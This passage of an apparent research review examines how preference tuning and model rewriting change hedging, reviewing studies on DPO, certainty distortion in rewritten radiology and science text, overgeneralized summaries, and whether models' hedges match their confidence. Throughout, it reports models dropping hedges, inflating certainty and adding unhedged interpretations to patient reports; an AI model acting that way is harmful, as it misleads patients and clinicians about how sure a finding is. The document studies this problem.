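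| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The large reductions appear only after many passes, when standard DPO has done a lot of damage. Developers usually make only a few passes, so they could probably expect something closer to the smaller figures. After eight passes, accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it. But the cap only slowed the loss of calibration, as the calibration error still rose from 0.28 after one pass to 0.36 after ten.

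Bounded DPO probably wouldn't protect hedges from a mild dislike among raters. In the worked example where raters picked the hedged answer 45% of the time, the difference in reward was only 0.20, far below any of these caps, yet it cut hedging from 60% to 17%. The cap prevents extreme preferences, but hedges could still be lost through many small preferences in the same direction.

The information needed for better hedges may survive preference tuning. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Given one answer of each kind, a classifier for the original Mistral model identified the right one about 81% of the time. After ten passes of standard DPO, the figure was still 80%.

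### From sharper probabilities to wording

A model that concentrates its probability on fewer words won't necessarily hedge less. Suppose a base model would write "possible pneumonia" for a certain X-ray 60% of the time and "pneumonia" the other 40%. If tuning squares the odds of hedging, from 1.5 to 2.25, the tuned model would hedge 69% of the time. If the base model had hedged only 40% of the time, the same change would reduce hedging to 31%.

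Sharpening of this kind favors whichever wording was already most common. In radiology, a model might come to use "likely" for cases it would previously have divided among "likely", "possible" and "may represent". The reports would contain just as many hedges but distinguish fewer degrees of certainty.

Researchers have to examine the text itself to find out whether preference tuning reduces hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined text from older models and found more hedges than boosters before RLHF and the reverse afterwards. Most research on the style of tuned models has focused on other features.

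In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the openings of human-written texts, asked for 500-word continuations, and compared the results on 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the Llama base models imitated human text better than their tuned versions did. Tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "enlargement", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Larger models showed the same differences from human writing.

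The 66 features come from the linguist Douglas Biber, whose list includes hedges and verbs of possibility such as "may". Researchers could therefore use the same method to study how tuning changes hedging, although the main findings concern grammar and vocabulary. A grammatical habit can also affect a count of hedges. In "There is an opacity at the left base, suggesting pneumonia", the word "suggesting" begins a participial clause and is also one of the most common hedges in the chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied.

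The effect of tuning on style also seems to depend on the developer. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote ten essays. The base model used four em dashes in about 8,200 words and the tuned model used none, while an OpenAI model used 14 per 1,000 words. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but Llama's tuning also included supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison did not include OpenAI's base model. The same caution applies to hedges, which one company's raters or style guide might remove and another's might add.

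Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, studied behavior in psychology experiments rather than prose. They collected about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to those responses. Tuned models nearly always predicted them less well than their base versions did. The average differences were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, but they have grown with newer models. In the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

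The decline appeared after training for instructions, for reasoning and for images, so it isn't specific to preference tuning. Further training doesn't always cause it, however. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in some of these experiments, predicted behavior better than its base model did, even in experiments it had not seen. If this carries over to writing, developers might preserve professional hedging by including enough of it in the training examples.

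### Preference tuning of radiology report generators

Several research groups have applied preference tuning to models that write radiology reports directly from images. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to stop their model from referring to earlier exams it had not seen. The model had learned from real reports, which often compare a new X-ray with an older one, so it wrote sentences such as "There has been interval increase in right-sided opacity" even when given only one image.

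The researchers took 19,806 real reports that mentioned earlier scans and had GPT-4 remove those mentions. They then used DPO with the edited report as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. For comparison, they also used supervised fine-tuning on the edited reports alone.

| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with at least one such line |
|---|---|---|
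| Original model | 1.34 | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% |
| Standard DPO | 0.42 | 27% |
| DPO, unchanged lines count half | 0.28 | 21% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% |

DPO cut the unwanted references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while fine-tuning on the same edited text made almost no difference. This is good evidence that preference tuning can suppress a type of stock phrase in radiology reports, and that the improvement comes from showing the model the rejected version. DPO worked even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from the edited text.

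Standard DPO left clinical accuracy about the same. The version that removed the most references did worse in a small check by radiologists, who found a serious error in 85% of its 33 reports, compared with 64% for the original model. (Both rates are far too high for clinical use.)

"Cannot exclude" is also a stock phrase, so DPO could presumably remove it in the same way if the rejected reports contained it and the chosen ones didn't. The reports could end up differing like this by accident. One original report read "perhaps increased opacity along the left lateral mid to lower lung", which GPT-4 rewrote as "Findings show increased opacity along the left lateral mid to lower lung". Banerjee and colleagues quote the rewrite to show that "increased" still implies an earlier scan, but they don't mention that losing "perhaps" turned a tentative finding into a definite one. One example can't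 show how often this happened, but if it was common, DPO also rewarded the model for dropping hedges.

In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to make a model more certain. They looked for "latent risks", findings that the model had reported correctly but with high token entropy. For each one, they created a rejected report by replacing the correct finding with the model's second choice. The full method, which also corrected outright mistakes, raised one measure of agreement with the radiologists' findings from 0.627 to 0.654 (1 would be perfect).

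Training on these latent risks lowered the average uncertainty score of correctly reported findings from 0.514 to 0.282. The score is the entropy of the least certain token in the name of the finding, so it measures token probabilities, not wording. A model could assign a higher probability to the word "pneumonia" and still write "possible" in front of it. Lower uncertainty about correct findings is good only if uncertainty about wrong ones stays high, and Hu and colleagues report the change only for correct findings.

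Their method also records each finding as either present or absent, with no category for doubt, so "possible pneumonia" has to count as one or the other. GPT-4o then writes the chosen report by combining the radiologist's findings with the style of the model's own draft. If the software records "possible pneumonia" as present and the draft stated pneumonia plainly, the chosen report could easily lose the hedge.

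*Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used automatic scores as rewards instead of human choices. Some scores measure how many words or phrases the generated report shares with the radiologist's, and others check disease labels. Word overlap provides only a small reward for keeping a hedge. BLEU-1, for example, is based on the share of generated words that also occur in the radiologist's report, with a penalty for being too short. In an otherwise perfect 50-word report, omitting "possible" or replacing it with "definite" lowers the score by about 2%, the same as getting any other word wrong.

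None of these three studies counted hedges before and after tuning, and no published study of a radiology report generator seems to have done so. Part of the work would be easy, because Banerjee and colleagues created their edited reports for other researchers to use as well. GPT-4 rewrote 37,591 lines of the training reports, and comparing these with the originals would show how many hedges disappeared before preference tuning began.

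## What happens to hedges when models rewrite expert text

Belem and colleagues compared model rewrites with the original texts in science and radiology, and found "could be" changed to "are present". They had no diagnoses to check the wording against, so their results can establish that models change hedges, but not how much worse informed readers are as a result.

### Measuring a change in certainty

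Suppose that c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. The change from a source x_o to a model's rewrite x_M is then

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues also count increases and decreases separately.

The researchers have GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, rather than calculating c(x) for each. They first tried small language models that score one text at a time, but these missed subtle changes. One scored a finding 0.997 when it "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 when it "strongly" supported that conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini reads both texts without knowing which is the original and compares them on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The researchers count the pair as unchanged if the two verdicts point in opposite directions, and use the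 weaker verdict if the two differ only in strength.

To check this judge, 129 American adults with university degrees compared 240 pairs of texts. They often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while the typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, so the judge was at least as good as an additional human rater. All of the pairs came from science, so this check did not cover the judge's verdicts on single radiology sentences.

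The judge may well have trouble with radiology wording. One radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude on this study", and a model rewrote this to say that the scan made it "difficult to determine" whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, although both versions leave the question open.

An earlier test gives a rough idea of how often the judge is wrong. The researchers had other models edit science sentences to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, and tried the judge on 100 of each. It recognized 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases, but it labeled 13 of the pairs meant to be equal as changed, nine as more certain and four as less certain. With the same error rates on radiology sentences, a measured distortion rate of 25% would correspond to a true rate of about 15%, and the judge's errors would add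 to the apparent inflation. This correction is approximate because the final judge used a different scale and some of the "equal" pairs may have differed slightly.

### Results for single sentences

Belem and colleagues had five models each paraphrase 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. The models also rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original. The last two columns average the two radiology tasks.

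| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: for patients | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 16 | 9 |
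| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 12 | 20 |

Between 12.5% and 38.3% of the radiology rewrites changed in certainty, and four of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it. One radiologist offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the cause. In another case, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", which loses the hint that the heart's size was borderline.

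Llama 3.3 is the exception, lowering certainty in 20% of its radiology rewrites and raising it in 12%. But this result depends on the scoring model. When Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with an older one, Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of rewrites and lowered it in only 1.2%. Distortion was also less common overall with the older scoring model, at 6–13% of rewrites for the same five models, and nearly all of it raised certainty. The evidence that models raise certainty in radiology is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they do so or for Llama's tendency to lower it.

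The rates also depend on which sentences the researchers chose. They deliberately took half of the radiology sentences from a group that sounded uncertain, whereas only about 15% of the findings in the reports Rabaey and colleagues studied were tentative. A hedged sentence has more room to become firmer, so this choice favors inflation. To allow for that, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sentences with the most certain quarter. Models generally strengthened 25–30% of the uncertain radiology sentences and weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones, so the extra room to become firmer doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

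Many of the changes were slight. In the news rewrites, where distortion was most common, the judge rated the change as clear in only 4.3–15.6% of cases. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases.

Surprisingly, most models preserved certainty better when they simplified a radiology sentence for patients than when they paraphrased it. This may be because the simplification prompt required them to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, while the paraphrasing prompt required little more than a one-sentence paraphrase, so the result does not show that simplification is inherently safer.

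### Repeated rewriting and whole reports

Medical text often goes through several versions. A hospital might use one model to summarize a radiology report for the discharge letter and another to explain the letter to the patient. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences with inflated certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points, while the share with deflated certainty hardly changed. In science, most of the distortion happened in the first paraphrase.

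One radiology sentence originally said that an opacity "could represent an early pneumonia". A later version read "infiltrates are suggested by", and a still later one read "infiltration is evidenced by". "Suggested" is still a hedge, so a program that only checked whether the first rewrite contained one would have missed the start of this gradual strengthening. Radiology sentences may be more prone to it because they start with more hedges. The X-ray sources had 4.84 words or phrases marking uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings.

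Distortion was much less common in whole reports. Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase and simplify 800 complete findings sections, each with at least one uncertain sentence. Only 2–5% of the sentences changed in certainty, partly because most sentences in a report are plain descriptions. Claude and Gemini raised certainty at least four times as often as they lowered it, while Qwen3 and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often.

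A rate of 2–5% per sentence can still affect many patients. The source reports averaged about six sentences, so if the changes were spread at random, 12–28% of reports would have at least one. The percentages are less reliable than those for single sentences, because the judge also had to match each statement with its counterpart and no independent group checked the results. They also exclude hedges that were lost because the model dropped the whole finding.

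In 500 scientific abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims. They increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. This task included one-sentence summaries, which leave little room for qualifications.

### Larger models and more careful prompts

Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, well below Haiku's 74.8%, but on radiology paraphrases the two were almost equal, at 27.4% and 29.1%. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 19.0% of the radiology paraphrases, compared with 25.8% for GPT-5.4 nano and 11.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, so it might have been biased toward its own wording, but the older scoring model ranked the GPT versions in the same order, which makes this less likely.

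Belem and colleagues also added instructions to the science prompts. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then also not to invent anything, and finally also to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

With the last instruction, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In paraphrases, the share of sentences made more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, but the share made less certain fell only from about 24% to 21%. The models still changed the certainty of about two sentences in five, but a hospital that checked only the average certainty of its rewrites might conclude that the instruction had solved the problem. The researchers did not test these instructions on radiology.

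### Summaries of research

A summary can also overstate a finding by making it apply too widely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- A statement about the study's participants becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
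- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense, as if it held beyond the sample.
- A description becomes a recommendation, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" turns into "doctors should recommend the therapy".

None of these requires removing a hedge. "The drug may reduce strokes" is broader than "the drug reduced strokes in this trial", even though it adds a hedge. But removing the limits on a result has much the same effect as removing "to the lobar level" from the CT report on pulmonary embolism, because readers will think the evidence covers more than it does.

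Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves, but the models differed greatly. When asked simply to summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion, Llama 3.3 produced 89 summaries with one and Claude 2 produced 19. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts.

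Asking models for accuracy often made them more likely to generalize beyond the limits of a study. When told to avoid inaccuracies, DeepSeek drew a broad conclusion in 87 of the 100 summaries, up from 46 with the simple prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with human experts. For 100 medical articles, they collected the summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in these. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so condensing a paper doesn't have to broaden its claims. (This comparison involved only GPT models and DeepSeek, so it doesn't apply to the more careful Claude models.)

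Summaries can also remove hedges without sounding more assertive. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model to summarize the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos, most of them misleading. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" became much rarer, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also declined. Most of the speakers were not careful experts, and some of the lost hedges were probably verbal filler. Still, a second model asked to identify the misleading videos missed 32 of 64 when it read the summaries and only one when it read the full transcripts. Wake and colleagues conclude that changes in certainty alone do not explain this, since the summaries also removed emotional language and made technical terms more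 prominent.

### Simplified reports for patients

Researchers have studied simplified radiology reports extensively, but mostly to find out whether patients can understand them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. Clinicians rated the simplified reports 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness.

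The review's primary and secondary outcomes do not include expressed certainty. A lost hedge might have lowered the accuracy rating or counted as an error, but only if the clinician noticed it and thought it mattered. About 7.2% of the reports had an error of some kind, and the rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9% in the two studies that counted them. These rates aren't comparable to Belem and colleagues' 2–5%, which is a share of sentences and includes slight changes.

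*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026) did not measure certainty either. Three models simplified 60 fictional German reports, and two radiologists found potentially harmful errors in 10% of the reports from Mixtral, 8.3% of those from Llama 3 and none from GPT-4o. The errors they looked for included wrong diagnoses, such as liver cancer in place of metastases from another cancer.

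The simplified reports were also longer because they explained medical terms, averaging 244 to 275 words compared with 56 for the originals. Even if GPT-4o had kept every hedge and added none, the number of hedges per 1,000 words would have fallen by almost 80%, so researchers need to check what happened to each hedged finding.

*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject of uncertainty, but measured how readers felt. The study randomly assigned 100 adults in a German hospital's waiting area to read either a conventional brain MRI report or a version that GPT-4o had simplified. They did not know that AI was involved. The simplified version scored 4.03 out of 5 for tone and trust, and the original scored 2.83.

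One of the three questions behind that score asked whether readers felt uncertain afterwards, and less uncertainty counted as better. This makes sense if the uncertainty came from not understanding the words. But a patient whose report says "possible tumor" should still be uncertain after reading it, and a model could improve its score by deleting "possible". Horr and colleagues warn that readers' higher trust in a simpler text may not be warranted.

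Two experienced radiologists had approved GPT-4o's simplified report, but it made several claims that the original did not establish. It attributed the patient's headache to the tumor, a meningioma. It also described the blood supply to the brain as normal because the arteries looked normal, and it interpreted a thickened sinus lining as mild chronic inflammation. In each case, GPT-4o added an interpretation that the radiologist had not offered and stated it plainly, rather than deleting a hedge.

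This single report can't show how often reviewers miss such changes, but it suggests that expert approval of a fluent draft is not a complete safeguard, particularly when the draft sounds medically plausible. Horr and colleagues recommend that reviewers use explicit criteria, including whether the text preserves diagnostic uncertainty.

### Human journalists and press officers

People also remove hedges when they pass on scientific findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that about 30% of findings are inflated in press releases, news and social media. A model trained on this material could learn to remove hedges without any preference tuning.

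To compare models with journalists, Belem and colleagues applied their judge to real news sentences about the same 397 findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of the journalists' sentences, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the models' news rewrites. The models therefore seem to exaggerate journalistic habits.

However, the comparison probably favors the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match, which would exclude many of the worst distortions. They did not filter the models' rewrites this way. The journalists may also have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, while the models saw one sentence. A fairer experiment would give both the same sentences and instructions.

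### Hedges in machine-learning papers

If researchers use models to polish their papers, hedges might also disappear from the scientific literature. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences and compared abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost the same.

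Hedges were already rare in these abstracts, which average 177 words. They fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Hedging also fell within individual conferences, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the overall decline isn't just a result of including different conferences in the two periods.

Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common, so they take the loss of hedges without such a rise as a sign of AI-assisted writing. This is not very convincing, because words like "achieve" and "outperform" mostly report results, and authors can become less cautious without reporting more of them. Machine learning's subject matter also changed greatly over these years, and the field may now publish more papers with benchmark results that need little hedging.

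The bigger problem is that nobody recorded which authors had used a model. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period and the other abstracts had not changed, a 22.8% decline in hedges would mean that models had removed practically every hedge from the abstracts they modified. Machine-learning researchers may use models more than other computer scientists, and use probably grew in 2025, so models could still account for much of the decline, but something else probably contributed. Even if models caused the entire decline, that would not show whether preference tuning was responsible.

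### Possible causes

The results from Belem and colleagues rule out some simple explanations for inflation, including that models strengthen claims they already believe. The researchers asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and the changes in certainty.

Hedges can disappear even when a model barely changes a text's length. Shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often, but in news rewrites whose length differed from the source by at most one word, several models still raised certainty in about 45–55% of cases. A model can do this by replacing a weak verb with a strong one, as when Claude changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that".

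Genre habits probably explain part of the inflation in news, since Claude and Gemini adopted the usual phrases of science journalism while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's wording. They explain the radiology results less well, because radiology reports are full of hedges and a model that imitated the genre should have kept them.

The remaining possible explanation is training after the base model, including preference tuning. Belem and colleagues consider this plausible because raters and reward models can penalize hedges, but the evidence that they do comes from question answering, not rewriting. They tested only tuned assistants, so their results can't separate the effects of different training stages.

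In the main experiments, the models chose each word partly at random. When they always chose the most probable word instead, distortion in the science tasks rose by 9–20%, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain. A model's most probable wording thus seems to be firmer than its typical wording. Since tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer words, it might inflate certainty even if no rater disliked hedges.

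This evidence is weak because Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralization. Removing the randomness cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. They tested different models and measured how broad claims were rather than how certain, and either difference could explain the conflict. A further study could have the base and tuned versions of one model rewrite the same reports at several levels of randomness.

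## Whether a model's own hedges carry information

When a model answers a question itself, researchers have no original wording to check its hedges against, so they compare the hedges with the model's confidence or accuracy. Counting hedges isn't enough, because a model could put "possibly" in front of every answer.

### Comparing wording with confidence

Yona and colleagues gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim after seeing only the answer. A language model, Gemini Ultra, estimated it, and its estimates for common hedges roughly matched a survey of people. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the first. For an answer that makes a single claim,

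faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model answers "I think he was born in 1961", which sounds about 60% certain, so its decisiveness is 0.6. If 14 of 20 further answers agree, the model's confidence is 0.7. The two scores differ by 0.1, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.9. Without "I think", decisiveness would be 1 and faithfulness only 0.7.

A model that is nearly always confident could do well on this measure by never hedging. To prevent that, the researchers sorted answers into ten levels of confidence and gave each level equal weight. On the resulting average, a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

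Researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on factual questions and scored how well the models' hedging matched their confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed, and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Two other prompts told them to hedge when unsure. Only two of the 20 results with these prompts were above 0.60, and the best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. The hedges were only weakly related to confidence, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge some they gave inconsistently.

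The score can reward a model for hedging vaguely by default. If a model made every answer sound 50% certain, its wording would be off by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75. That is higher than any model in the study scored, although such hedges would carry no information. A model's score can therefore rise because it hedges more, even if it doesn't hedge the right answers.

### What a hedge means from task to task

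A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. Readers, or a program, could then learn how often its answers containing "perhaps" are right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for such consistency in seven models, using seven sets of questions that included medical exam questions and legal cases. They studied hedges and boosters, together called epistemic markers. If a model is right in 80 of the 100 answers that contain "fairly certain", the marker's confidence is 80%.

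These values held up fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. On a different set the error rose to 18 points. The order of the markers changed too, so a phrase that signaled a safer answer in one field often didn't in another. (The average rank correlation between sets was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.)

Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that markers with an accuracy below 10% were very rare. This criticism seems unfair because all the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, so even guessing would be right at least a fifth of the time.

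A harder set of questions lowers accuracy whatever words the model uses, so some of this drift may have nothing to do with hedging. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid part of this problem by measuring the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. For a marker E,

marker internal confidence of E = the average confidence of all sentences that contain E

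They estimated confidence from repeated answers, much as Yona and colleagues did. The study covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets, mostly on general knowledge, science and reasoning. They prompted the models to use at most one marker per sentence and treated sentences without a marker as a separate category.

When the model used a hedge such as "I think" on new questions from the same dataset, its confidence differed from the hedge's usual value by 0.12 on average. On other datasets, the difference was 0.20. For example, "I think" might go with 70% confidence in one subject and 50% or 90% in another.

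The models kept their markers in a fairly stable order across datasets when plain sentences were included, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and plain sentences. The table shows the rank correlation between datasets, with and without the plain sentences, for the five models in the paper's summary of this test.

| Model | Plain sentences included | Markers only |
|---|---|---|
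| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five, the presence of a hedge is a much more reliable signal than the choice of hedge. The markers' confidence values were also close together, with a standard deviation within each dataset of only 8% to 29% of the mean. At 20%, for example, markers that averaged 0.70 would mostly fall between 0.56 and 0.84. Larger models used their markers more consistently, but the markers' confidence values tended to be closer together.

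*MetaFaith* (2025) found that models generally fail to match their wording to their confidence, and that prompts improved the match by up to 61%. Some of these prompts tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. When Liu and Cohan tried one of this kind on four models, the markers became even less distinct. The spread between them shrank in all four models, falling from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt may have brought the wording closer to the models' confidence on average while making individual hedges less informative, since the weakness in the faithfulness score would allow both.

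The largest mismatches between confidence and wording involved hedges that accompanied high confidence. This suggests that models often hedge out of habit, on claims they would repeat almost every time. But Huang and colleagues found that tuned models often repeat the same wrong answer, which makes repetition an unreliable sign of confidence, so some of these hedges may have been more justified than the measure implies.

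### Putting given probabilities into words

Researchers can avoid having to estimate a model's confidence by giving the model a set of probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated a medical or weather program that produces 100 estimates of the same risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The center of the estimates shows how likely the event is, and their spread shows how sure the program is.

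Nine models were given prompts that presented numbers as predictions about cancer, severe drug allergy, floods and three less serious matters. The models had to describe each prediction's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and its uncertainty with one of seven, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

The estimates came from Beta distributions with a chosen peak m and concentration k:

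α = m(k − 2) + 1, β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

A larger k makes the curve narrower. Ten values of each parameter gave 100 distributions. The calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and takes off points for phrases a model never uses. A perfect score is 1.

GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood, scoring 0.96, and chose the same phrase every time it was given the same numbers. It was just as consistent about uncertainty, but its calibration score there was only 0.37, and no other model reached 0.40. A hospital that tested such a system only by asking the same question twice would not detect the poor calibration.

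The models did no better when the prompt stated m and k directly, so bad arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. They all used only moderate phrases for uncertainty, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the spread.

The test exaggerates the models' vagueness because its score treats k as the measure of uncertainty, although the spread of the estimates also depends on m. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues rescored the answers using the variance, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even the widest distribution had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so the models had good reason to avoid "completely uncertain", and they lost points for avoiding it. However, the narrowest distributions had standard deviations below 2 points, which "highly certain" would have described well, and the models rarely used such firm phrases.

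All nine models also overstated likelihood on average, judging their likelihood phrases by published probability ranges for the same words. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only 0.01 and was off by 0.08 when errors in both directions counted, while most of the others were off by 0.24 to 0.41. In medicine, overstating likelihood can make a report more alarming without making it sound more certain, as when a model calls a 20% risk of cancer "about as likely as not".

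### Knowing the words and using them

Models give probability words roughly the same meanings as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models assigned to 11 expressions with the averages Mosteller and Youtz had collected from people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the expected values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

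The models tended to give the other words higher values than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. So if a model writes "side effects are unlikely", the patient may picture a smaller risk than the model assigns to "unlikely". The abstract emphasizes that this bias is larger for negative words, but the extra difference was only about 2 points and could be due to chance.

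Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to match, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7 points, which is worse than the 25 points it would have missed by answering "50" every time.

Context can distort how models read hedging words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 matched people on some words but not all, and that differences also appeared in Chinese contexts. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked people and ten models how sure a speaker was, using sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." Seven of the models answered much as people did. When the sentences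 contained checkable claims, however, whether the claim was true affected the models' readings far more than people's.

In one example from that study, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that each called a finding "probable". It used "conclude" in the headline about human-caused climate change, and "suggests" and "possible" in the one about vaccines and autism. Changing the stated certainty like this would be dangerous in a summary of a radiology report, but it may not be common, since *From 'May' to 'Is'* found almost no such effect when models rewrote scientific claims.

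A model can also define a word correctly and still use it badly. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the values people assign to 115 expressions. They then worked out which values would best predict whether a model's answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science exam questions.

| Phrase | Value for people | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
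|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

By this measure, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". But the fitted values are weights, not the share of answers that were right, so the weight of 0.00 for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer with that word was wrong. That weight may also be based on few cases.

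The weights show that the hedges contained some information. On the science questions, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 70% of the time. On school arithmetic problems, Duan and colleagues got about 60% with the fitted values but only 41% with the human ones, which is worse than guessing. A person would have judged those arithmetic answers slightly better by reversing GPT-4o's hedges than by taking them at face value.

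### Hedging for effect

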